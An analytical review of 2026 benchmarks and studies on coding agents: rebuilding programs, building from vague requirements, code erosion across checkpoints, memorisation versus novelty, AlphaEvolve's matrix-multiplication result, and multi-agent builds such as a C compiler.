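nickcheng0921 (2026), in *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, objects that having the finished program is unlike any software development he has seen outside reverse engineering. The objection applies to MirrorCode too. Someone who asks for a new `logsum` normally doesn't have a working copy for the programmer to consult.

Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user chooses a particular option. But the program immediately produces an output for every input, including inputs its designers never considered, while a real customer may be unsure, change their mind or give two people different answers. An agent could therefore do very well on both benchmarks and still be poor at working out what a customer wants.

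Removing this difficulty brings the benchmarks closer to isolating design and coding, because vague instructions are much less likely to explain an agent's failure to rebuild a program. The benchmarks also resemble some real jobs, such as replacing an old program whose owner has lost the source code. Other software may depend on that program's exact output.

When the original program is the standard, its bugs count as correct behaviour. If the old `logsum` puts midnight errors in the wrong day and a test covers that case, an agent that fixes the bug will fail that test, even though most users would welcome the fix. Exact output matching can also penalise harmless improvements, such as a clearer error message.

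Users also care about qualities that these tests don't measure. Both benchmarks use command-line programs, so they provide little evidence of whether an agent can design a pleasant graphical interface. ProgramBench also doesn't score speed or memory use, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a rebuild could match the original's behaviour while running orders of magnitude slower.

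## Tests of building from written requirements and then extending the result

An agent that builds from written requirements has no original program to run when the requirements leave something out. Four benchmarks test this work, giving the agent progressively less structure. The older two are Commit0 and NL2Repo-Bench, and the newer two are *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

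| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (2024) | A Python library with its classes and function signatures in place but the function bodies missing, and tests that the agent can run | 54 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (December 2025) | A prose description of a Python project and an empty workspace | 104 |
| Zero2Repo (October 2026) | Detailed requirements, a contract that fixes the public interface, and an empty workspace | 17 |
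| ICAE-Bench (July 2026) | A short, vague request and a simulated user who answers questions | 480 |

### From function skeletons to vague requests

Commit0 gives the agent the program's design. For `logsum`, the agent might get a function called `count_errors(lines)` with a description, and would only have to write the body. Even so, no agent reproduced a complete library in the original evaluation.

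NL2Repo-Bench gives agents no code skeleton, but Peng and colleagues note that its descriptions still contain implementation details. The benchmark also restores the original project's packaging and tests before scoring, so agents don't have to get the packaging right. At its launch, the strongest agents passed fewer than 40% of the tests on average.

In Zero2Repo, the contract fixes the names of functions and commands, their arguments and their error types, while the agent chooses the architecture and algorithms. The requirements are unusually detailed. For example, one task is to write a parser for TOML, a configuration file format. Its requirements let the user supply a function that converts decimal numbers, and they specify which kind of error the parser must raise if that function returns a list. The benchmark's builders checked that the requirements cover every behaviour the hidden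 tests examine. This makes the tests fair, but few customers write requirements in such detail, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent can work out what a customer wants.

The agent has two hours per task, and a task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. These are some of the results from 18 October 2026, with one run per task at high reasoning effort:

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Total cost |
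|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 of 17 | $80.57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 of 17 | $195.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 of 17 | $80.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 of 17 | $178.33 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 of 17 | $16.48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 7 of 17 | $3.36 |

The two leading models' scores each differed by three tasks between harnesses, though some of that difference may be chance. The first 11 tasks are based on well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training, so scores on unfamiliar projects could be lower.

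Most of the programs that failed were close to passing. The 18 combinations of model and harness made 306 attempts, and 134 succeeded. In another 121, the agent submitted a program that failed at least one test, and 95 of those programs passed at least 90% of their tests. GPT-6 Astra's two failed programs in Codex passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. No model succeeded at writing a navigation filter in C, but the best attempt passed 316 of 320 tests. If Zero2Repo used ProgramBench's "almost resolved" threshold of 95%, 214 of the 306 attempts would earn credit, or 70% instead of 44%.

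The remaining 51 attempts did not get a complete score. The agent ran out of time in 28 of them and stopped without submitting anything in 19. None of the 51 came from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, so this seems to be mostly a problem for weaker models.

ICAE-Bench gives the agent much less information. Peng and colleagues prepared a detailed requirements document for each of 480 open-source projects, then shortened the documents from an average of 6,764 tokens to 276. The agent can ask up to 16 questions of a simulated user, a language model that can answer only from prepared records. A request for `logsum` might read "a tool that summarises the errors in our logs", and the agent would learn how to handle damaged lines only by asking.

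Claude Opus 4.8 passed 38.2% of the test cases and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%, both in Claude Code. These percentages include credit for programs that only partly work. Depending on the model, between one and 13 of the 480 programs passed every case. The vague requests don't fully explain the low scores, because the original projects average 35,533 lines and the models are older than the leaders on Zero2Repo.

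Peng and colleagues tried several ways of supplying the missing information, using 50 of the smaller projects. When they attached all the prepared answers to the request, so the agent didn't need to ask, four of the six models still did worse than with the full document. Allowing more questions didn't reliably help either. With a limit of 24 questions instead of 16, GLM-5.1 found more of the hidden requirements, but its score fell from 37.4% to 34.4%.

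Putting a set of runnable example tests in the workspace made a much bigger difference, raising GLM-5.1's score from 37.4% to 61.8%. The model could have asked for the same examples, but it would have had to collect them and write its own test script. Although the examples count towards the score, results on other cases improved too. The result covers only one model on small projects, but it fits the explanation that visible tests account for much of the gap between MirrorCode and ProgramBench.

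### Why web applications score so high

Scores on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* are far higher. On 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 93.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 92.4% and Gemini 4 Argon with 91.9%, all in the OpenHands harness. Each task describes a complete web application to the agent in less than a page of non-technical language. One example is Zeeter, a site where users post short messages, follow each other and search. The agent has up to five hours or 1,000 turns, can search the web, and has a workspace with ready-made services for logins, databases, payments and email.

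Another agent then tests the application by using it in a browser. Each application has 20–60 tests, and each test is a series of steps, such as logging in, writing a post and checking that a follower can see it. A test passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. The application's score is the share of its tests that pass, and the model's score is the average over all applications.

This generous scoring explains part of the difference. An application that fails one test in 20 still scores 95%, but would score zero on Zero2Repo. If Zero2Repo also averaged the share of tests passed, GPT-6 Astra's score in Codex would be 99.8% instead of 88.2%. Conversely, an application with 40 independent tests and a 93.8% chance of passing each has only about an 8% chance of passing them all. Failures probably cluster in the worst applications, so more of the others would pass every test. But Vals AI reports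 that no model consistently produces applications that do.

In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5% on Vibe Code Bench and 38.2% on ICAE-Bench. ICAE-Bench gives partial credit too, so partial credit alone can't explain the gap. The difference is probably in what the tests check. Vibe Code Bench includes some edge cases, but many of its tests cover the main uses of a common kind of application, and a browsing agent can presumably handle an unexpected button label. ICAE-Bench compares outputs with fixed answers, and many of its cases test boundary values and other awkward inputs.

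The high scores reflect real progress, since Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored 20.6% on the same version of Vibe Code Bench in the same harness.

### Extending the same program at successive checkpoints

The tests described so far all end when the agent submits its first version. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend the programs they wrote. It contains 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from an empty workspace. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own code, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests.

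In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version searches Python files for exact text and simple patterns. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++. Later checkpoints add searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python throughout its first version will have to rewrite much more than one that keeps the language-specific parts separate.

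The benchmark has three solve rates. The table gives them for GPT-5.5, which led the original evaluation on the strict measure, and for two newer models on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which includes models from September 2026:

| Solve rate | Tests that must pass | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-6 Astra, extra high | Claude Opus 5.5, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All tests for this checkpoint and every earlier one | 14.8% | 16.3% | 14.3% |
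| Isolated | All tests for this checkpoint | 28.1% | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Core | Only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows | 66.8% | 69.4% | 74.0% |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest core rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest isolated rate, at 32.1%. None of the 15 models in the original evaluation completed a whole problem.

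Progress on the strict measure has been very slow. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by three checkpoints out of 196, although they scored 69.9% and 89.6% respectively on Vibe Code Bench.

The large gap between the core and isolated rates shows that the agents usually implement what the specification says but miss cases it doesn't spell out. Zero2Repo's requirements state those cases, which may be why its scores are so much higher.

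The strict rate is harder to interpret. Suppose the first version of `logsum` fails one test for an empty file. Unless the agent fixes that fault, every later version will also fail the strict standard, even if everything the agent adds is correct. A low strict rate therefore shows that agents rarely deliver a version a user could rely on completely, but it is not evidence that new changes keep breaking old features.

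### Whether the code gets worse

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their measure of structural erosion starts with cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate routes that execution can take through a function. Each `if` or loop adds at least one. They give every function a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and define erosion as the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10.

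Suppose `logsum` has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200 and the small ones have 25 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%. If the agent adds an option by putting 44 lines and ten branches into the large function, that function's mass becomes 30 × √144 = 360 and erosion rises to 78%. If the agent splits the same code between two new functions, erosion falls to about 56%.

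Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match at least one rule for identifying wasteful code. One rule flags code that compares two numbers to find the smaller one instead of calling Python's `min` function.

Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, mostly because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches for new options. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub:

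| | Agents | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

The verbosity comparison is a little unfair to agents, because the researchers based the rules on wasteful patterns in agents' code, and human programmers may have bad habits that the rules don't cover. The erosion measure doesn't have this problem. Rates of change are hard to compare on either measure, because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the human figures come from a random sample of each project's commits.

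A prompt that told agents to avoid verbose and over-complicated code worked well at first. For GPT-5.5, it cut average erosion from 49% to 21%, below that of the human projects, and verbosity from 32% to 21%. But the code usually still deteriorated as the agent extended it, and the strict solve rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

This result suggests that messy code isn't the main reason agents fail later checkpoints. If it were, tidier code should have helped. The leaderboard is consistent with this. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort had the most eroded code of the 34 entries, at 79%, but also the second-highest strict rate, at 15.3%. In problems of this length, erosion is a poor guide to whether the next change will work. It may matter more over dozens of changes than over eight, and it probably matters to people who have to read the code.

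### Modifying code that an agent wrote

In each SlopCodeBench problem, the agent writes a new program at the first checkpoint and changes it at later ones, mostly by adding features. The benchmark therefore roughly compares writing a program with modifying one the agent wrote itself. Across the models, the core solve rate fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. The isolated rate, which ignores faults in earlier features, fell from about 26% to 7%. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

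Agents' lower scores on later checkpoints don't necessarily show that extending a program is harder for them than writing one, because the later features may simply be harder. In the code search tool, for example, searching by structure is more demanding than searching for exact text, whoever wrote the existing code. Crashes also pull down the later figures, because when an agent crashed partway through a problem, the remaining checkpoints scored zero. The drop was small on the more exhaustive tests of new functionality, where the pass rate fell from 62.7% to 57.7%.

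A cleaner experiment would have the same agent add the same late-stage feature twice, once to its own code and once to a well-designed program written by someone else. Without that comparison, the results show that agents get worse at these projects as they continue, but not how much of the decline comes from their earlier decisions.

Undetected faults in earlier work are one plausible source of later trouble. In November 2026, Patel, Liao and colleagues studied such faults in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, using 212 pairs of changes to open-source projects. In each pair, a programmer's change passed review but introduced a defect, which a later change repaired. One such change, to how the testing tool Pytest recognised isolated Python installations, overlooked those created by conda, a widely used package manager. Users reported the problem 23 days later.

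The agent receives only the first task, but its patch has to pass the tests for both that task and the later repair. Eleven models completed the first task 60.7% of the time on average, but they completed it and avoided the defect fixed by the later repair only 14.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 24.5%. When Patel and colleagues described the defect and asked for a repair, five of the models succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, so the agents could usually fix these defects but didn't notice them.

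The benchmark contains only cases in which the human programmer introduced the defect and the reviewers missed it. The original human patches would therefore score zero, so the low scores don't show that agents are worse at this than people. Although the benchmark uses existing projects written by people, the scores suggest that an agent extending its own program will often build on faults it hasn't noticed.

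Asking the agent to look for problems helps, but can reduce its success on the original task. Prompting GPT-5.6 Sol to consider unstated edge cases raised its combined success rate from 18.4% to 31.6% and barely changed its success on the original task. Having Claude Opus 5 review its finished patch raised its combined rate from 24.5% to 35.9% but lowered its success on the original task from 77.8% to 68.4%, because some of its extra corrections broke what already worked.

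Software also has to be usable by whoever builds on it next. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LibraryDesignBench to test this. An agent has four hours to write a library, such as one that helps programs read command-line options. The instructions list what the library must be able to do but let the agent design the interface. Three less capable models then use the library to write programs. The benchmark has 15 libraries and 242 programming problems in four languages.

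Each program's score is the square of the share of tests it passes, multiplied by a measure of simplicity. This measure compares the program's length and complexity with those of an expert's solution. A program that passes every test but is 1.5 times as long and complex as the expert's scores 67 out of 100.

| Library | Score | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% |
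| Established library written by people | 46.6 | 85.4% |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% |
| None | 34.4 | 86.4% |
| Written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% |

The libraries made almost no difference to the share of tests passed. A good library mainly let the other agents write shorter programs, and a bad one was worse than having no library. The leading agents designed libraries about as useful as the established ones, but in 11 of the 15 tasks their designs reproduced the established library's main abstractions.

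Orlanski and colleagues also examined 810 programs that failed some tests and were longer than they needed to be. In 64% of them, the extra code was mainly due to a library interface that was too rigid or too wordy. In only 14% was it mainly due to a missing capability. The agent had typically built the feature named in the instructions, but in a form that fitted one use and was hard to adapt to another.

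Such a library can pass all its own tests and still make the next program harder to write. GPT-6 Astra's score in Codex rose slightly, from 44.1 to 46.4, when the researchers told the model to sketch programs that would use the library before designing it, and to have other agents try out the result.

The agents in this test built on the libraries without having to change them, which is easier than the task in SlopCodeBench. But the results make it unlikely that code is a poor foundation merely because an agent wrote it. The best agents can produce a design that others can use, at least when the instructions make reuse the goal and good examples already exist. In SlopCodeBench, the agent knows only the current specification and has to guess which parts of its program will need to change.

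## How much of the generated code is new and how much is recalled

An agent that writes a working program from an empty workspace may have worked it out, or it may be relying on recall, reproducing code or designs from its training data. People who call generated code unoriginal can mean three things. The text may be copied, as when a generated `logsum` contains somebody's date-reading function line for line. The design may be familiar even though the text is new, since many published scripts read a file and keep a count for each hour. Or somebody may already have known the solution, which is also true of most software that people write.

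Researchers can test for copied text by comparing a model's output with its training data. They can test for reliance on familiar designs by changing the task so that remembered code is less useful. They can show that a solution is new only by using a problem that nobody had solved.

### Copied text and copied logic

Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading commercial models, so the best measurements come from open ones. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) took functions of 10–50 lines with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules, from the training data of four open models. They gave the model each function's name and arguments, with some of the code before it, and compared the model's continuation with the original.

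The researchers looked separately for similar text and similar behaviour. To compare behaviour, a coding agent ran both versions on about ten inputs, and the researchers counted the versions as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched.

A match doesn't prove that the model remembered the function, because some functions have only one natural form. Meeus and colleagues therefore gave the same prompt to an earlier version of the model that had not yet trained on that batch of data, and counted only the functions that the earlier version failed to reproduce. On one set of Python functions, the later version produced near-verbatim copies of 1.6%, but the earlier version had already copied 1.2%.

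With this correction, the models reproduced 0.3–1.0% of the functions almost word for word. They reproduced the logic of another 0.3–3.4% in different text, which a search for copied text would miss.

The rest of the code was not necessarily original, because the method deliberately excludes anything the earlier version could already write, which includes most common code. The larger of two related models also reproduced the logic of 20–70% more functions than the smaller one, so leading models may recall more. But an ordinary request is less likely to trigger recall, because it doesn't supply the opening of a training example. The study suggests that models rarely copy whole functions, but it can't show how often they rely on familiar designs.

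### Rebuilding a program in another language

An agent that rebuilds a well-known Go program might remember parts of its source code. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by rerunning ProgramBench and requiring each rebuild to use a different language from the original. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored noticeably lower, but the scores of all three GPT models rose by 4.2 points and those of the other four models hardly changed. Python's share of the rebuilds rose from 36% to 51%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are poor at choosing the language that suits them, and that the rule pushed some into a better choice.

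The rule didn't affect all the models equally, though. None of the original programs is in Python, so a model that would have chosen Python anyway didn't have to change language. Without the rule, GPT 5.4 wrote 79% of its rebuilds in Python, compared with 14% for Opus 4.7 and 20% for Opus 4.6. The rule therefore forced GPT 5.4 to change language on at most 21% of the tasks. Its scores on those tasks would have needed to rise by an average of 20 points to explain its whole gain, though some of that gain may be chance.

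The Opus scores may have fallen because those models could no longer use remembered code, or because they are worse at writing large programs in the languages they had to switch to. A model could also remember how the original works and translate it into the new language, which the rule doesn't prevent. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that most models weren't relying on copied text, but it is a weak test of whether they were relying on familiar designs.

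For MirrorCode, Epoch AI screened the target programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

It is hard to tell how large that contribution was. The memorised programs that the agents failed on may have been the harder ones, in which case recall could still have helped a good deal on the others. A fairer comparison would match programs by size and complexity, but 25 programs are too few to do this well. A screen that looks only for matching text will also miss the restructured logic that Meeus and colleagues found.

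### Programming in unfamiliar languages

Esoteric programming languages, which people design mainly as puzzles or jokes, provide a stronger test because there is little published code to remember. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. This program prints the letter A:

```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

It sets the first cell to 8, uses a loop to add 8 to the second cell eight times, adds 1 more, and prints character number 65.

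*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In five esoteric languages, no model scored above 11.2%, even though the prompt included the language's documentation. Adding three solved examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 points. The paper's workshop abstract concludes that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't enable "genuine learning".

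The models in those tests couldn't use tools, and giving them tools changed the result completely. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, reran the problems in four of the languages with coding agents. These are the scores for GPT-5.4 at its extra-high reasoning setting:

| Language | GitHub repositories | One answer | Up to five answers, with interpreter feedback | Coding agent |
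|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Python has 684,596 repositories by the same count. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% as an agent. As recently as March, the highest score in any one language listed on the EsoLang-Bench project page was 13.8%, by Codex on Brainfuck.

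The agents had much more freedom than the models in the earlier tests. They could run their code as often as they liked, submit three answers per problem, and keep files from one problem to the next. GPT-5.4's earlier failures evidently didn't mean it couldn't program in these languages.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose output was 24,500 bytes long and passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

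Much of the agents' success therefore came from converting an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This can't be the whole explanation, because 29 problems is still far more than the two GPT-5.4 solved with a single answer. The ban also made almost no difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare, where the agents hadn't needed generators.

The six agents in the study were within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages in the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Familiar tasks may therefore make models look more alike than they are. Describing the generator strategy to weaker agents hardly helped. However, one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64 when given a small library of helper code that contained no solutions.

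These tests have two weaknesses as measures of recall. Brainfuck is awkward for anyone to write, so low scores in it don't come only from a lack of training examples. Most of the problems are also standard exercises, such as calculating a factorial, so a model may already know exactly what to compute and only need to work out how to express it.

Rare languages with a practical purpose avoid the first weakness. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for manipulating algebraic expressions. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of the 100 tasks that depended on FORM's particular idioms. On a set of more general problems, though, DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 9 of the 22 that had a definite answer, and GLM-5.3 solved 7.

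The paper treats FORM as a language with a negligible presence in training data, but those nine solutions suggest that the model had seen at least some FORM code, since it could hardly have guessed the syntax otherwise. Similarly, *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) could establish that models had probably seen little code in Gleam and MoonBit, two recent languages, but not that they had seen none.

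Documentation and the chance to run code can partly replace training examples. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that learns Cangjie, another language unfamiliar to models, by exploring its documentation and testing code. The agent did better than both models with extra training on the language and a system that only retrieved relevant documentation.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for new solutions

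A model can't recall a solution that nobody has found. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, used a language model to write functions that helped solve part of an open mathematical problem. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change whole codebases, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The system, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), searches for better programs much as GenProg does, but a language model proposes the changes.

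Suppose an engineer wants a faster `logsum`. AlphaEvolve would work like this:

1. The engineer supplies a description of the goal, a version of `logsum` that works, and an evaluator. The evaluator rejects any version that gives wrong output and scores the others by speed.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better versions found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code. Google DeepMind used a fast model, Gemini Flash, to try many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, for more considered suggestions.
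4. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions, along with some that take a different approach, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.
6. It repeats steps 2–5, and the engineer takes the version with the highest score.

Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says the starting code should already be correct. The finished program is therefore a modified version of that code, however original the changes are. But the starting code can be very simple, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes it as typically a naive solution to the problem.

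### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The answer has 16 entries, and the usual method calculates each one by adding four products, which takes 64 multiplications in total. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so his method can be used once to multiply the blocks and again within each block product, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

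*AlphaEvolve* reports a method for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications. The language model improved a program that searched numerically for such methods, and that program, rather than the model itself, found this one.

The result needs careful wording, because 48 multiplications were already enough for some purposes. Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that uses the identity

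x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each entry of the answer is the sum of two expressions like the one on the left. The first product on the right has to be calculated separately for each expression, which takes 2 × 16 = 32 multiplications. The term x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, so the four rows need eight multiplications, and the columns of the second matrix need another eight. The total is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48.

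Winograd's identity works only if x₂y₂ = y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but generally false for matrices, so his method doesn't work on blocks. AlphaEvolve's method does, and it multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, splitting each into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks six times over would take (48/49)⁶, or about 88%, of the multiplications Strassen's method needs. The saving in time could be smaller because the method also needs additions. Mathematicians soon found a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't require complex numbers.

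The paper lists improvements for 14 matrix multiplication problems. According to a forum thread, *New 4x4 algorithm found*, none saved more than three multiplications. The gains are modest, but they are new results in a field that specialists had worked on for decades, and anyone can check them by expanding the formulas. They show that systems built on language models can do more than reproduce known solutions.

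Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine under the same conditions. This suggests the method doesn't depend on Google's models or unpublished software. These results are weaker evidence of discovery than AlphaEvolve's, though, because the later researchers knew which problems had better solutions and roughly how good they were.

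*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies AlphaEvolve to a wide range of mathematical problems, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses it to speed up calculations on encrypted data.

All of this work depends on an automatic scorer. A matrix formula is unusually easy to check, but most software has no automatic test of whether users will find it helpful. Even in suitable fields, developing the scorer can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, so the new solutions came partly from those experts.

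### Programs that compete against each other

*CodeClash* (2025) tests agents on objectives with no fixed right answer. Each agent maintains a program that competes against other agents' programs in an arena, where the goal might be to eliminate opponents, gather resources or make the most profit. In every round, the agents edit their programs within a limited number of turns. The arena then runs the programs against each other and declares a winner or a tie. An agent can't see its opponents' code, and it keeps nothing from earlier rounds except what it saved in its codebase.

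The study ran 1,680 tournaments with eight models in six arenas. The best models lost every round they played against expert human programmers. The agents' codebases also became messier and more repetitive over time.

The agents may lose partly because their score is harder to learn from than AlphaEvolve's. A losing agent has to work out why it lost, and its opponents may change their strategies before the next round, whereas AlphaEvolve can compare many candidates on a fixed scale. The defeats show that a score and repeated attempts aren't always enough for an agent to win, but not that agents can only reuse known strategies.

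The comparison with human programmers dates from November 2025, and newer models might do better. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) tries to improve how agents use the feedback by training a small open model to study the logs and reason about why it won or lost before it chooses its next edit.

### Whether all of this is recombination

One reader put the sceptical case well in a comment on the newsletter in which Epoch AI launched MirrorCode. The reader argued that the target programs are mostly collections of standard functions, with many examples in the training data and little overall architecture, so an agent can rebuild a large program by doing a long series of small, familiar jobs.

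This is probably right about many of the parts. Much of the code behind gotree's commands, for example, must be routine. But the agent had to make those parts work together well enough to pass all but one of the tests, and knowing how to write each part doesn't guarantee that. Human programmers also reuse a great deal, as Barr and colleagues found in the Apache projects, and Winograd's identity is itself a rearrangement of school algebra.

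If "recombination" means making a program from known operations, it covers all programs, including the most original ones people write. The claim that generated code is recombination is testable only if it implies that agents will do worse as tasks move further from their training data, even when difficulty and tools stay the same. The opposing view is that difficulty and feedback matter much more than familiarity, at least once an agent can read documentation and run its code.

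The results in esoteric languages partly support both sides. Without tools, GPT-5.4 solved nearly every problem in Python but almost none in the esoteric languages, as the recombination view predicts. With tools, it solved nearly all of them in the esoteric languages too. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the strongest agents "do not only retrieve familiar patterns", since they build tests and reusable code that make the new language manageable. A sceptic could answer that the generators were ordinary Python and the problems were textbook exercises. Both points are fair, but the sceptic would also have to explain the perfect scores in Whitespace, where the agents didn't need generators.

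A better experiment would use many pairs of programs of similar size and difficulty. One program in each pair would be public, like gotree. Researchers would write the other after the model's training ended, with an invented file format and unusual rules that require a different design from the standard one. The same agent would rebuild both with the same budget and the same proportion of visible tests. If it did much worse on the invented programs, much of its success on the public ones would come from recall. If it did about equally well on both, familiarity with the original code or design couldn't explain its success.

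## Reports of large programs built by agents

The gotree rebuild had to match a program of about 16,000 lines. In 2026, several developers reported much larger builds, with many agents working on one program at once. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a new C compiler. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, had agents build a web browser in January. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how agents translated Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust.

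| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A new compiler that can build the Linux kernel | A new web browser | The same program in another language |
| Agents at once | 16 | Hundreds | About 64 |
| Lines written | About 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Time | Two weeks | Close to a week | 11 days |
| Reported usage | 2.1 billion tokens, just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens | 79 billion tokens, about $165,000 |

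The token counts are only roughly comparable. For example, 72 billion of Bun's 79 billion tokens were cheap rereads of text the model had already processed.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to find the limits of Claude Opus 4.6. He asked for an optimising compiler, written in Rust, that was compatible with the established compiler GCC and used no outside libraries. He specified a few parts of the design and left the rest to the agents, which had no internet access.

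The agents wrote all the code from scratch, but the specification was unusually complete. C is thoroughly documented, and existing test suites show what a compiler should do with many small programs. The model's training data presumably also included the source code of other compilers.

No agent was in charge. Each one worked like this:

1. The agent copies the shared code into its own isolated workspace.
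2. It chooses a job and claims it by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same job, the version-control system Git makes the second one choose another.
3. It does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, uploads its own and removes the text file.
4. The harness starts a new session, which knows about earlier work only from the code and the notes in the project.

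Carlini also gave some agents standing jobs. One merged duplicate code, another criticised the design and a third maintained the documentation.

Most of the early jobs came from the test suites, because each agent could take a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is a single enormous job, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

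Carlini solved this with a harness that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had built, and the harness could narrow it down by handing some of them back to GCC. If one file in a group of 64 is at fault, repeatedly halving the group finds it in six builds. Agents that start from different random groups will usually find different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. A test suite alone would have shown that the kernel didn't start, but not which file was at fault.

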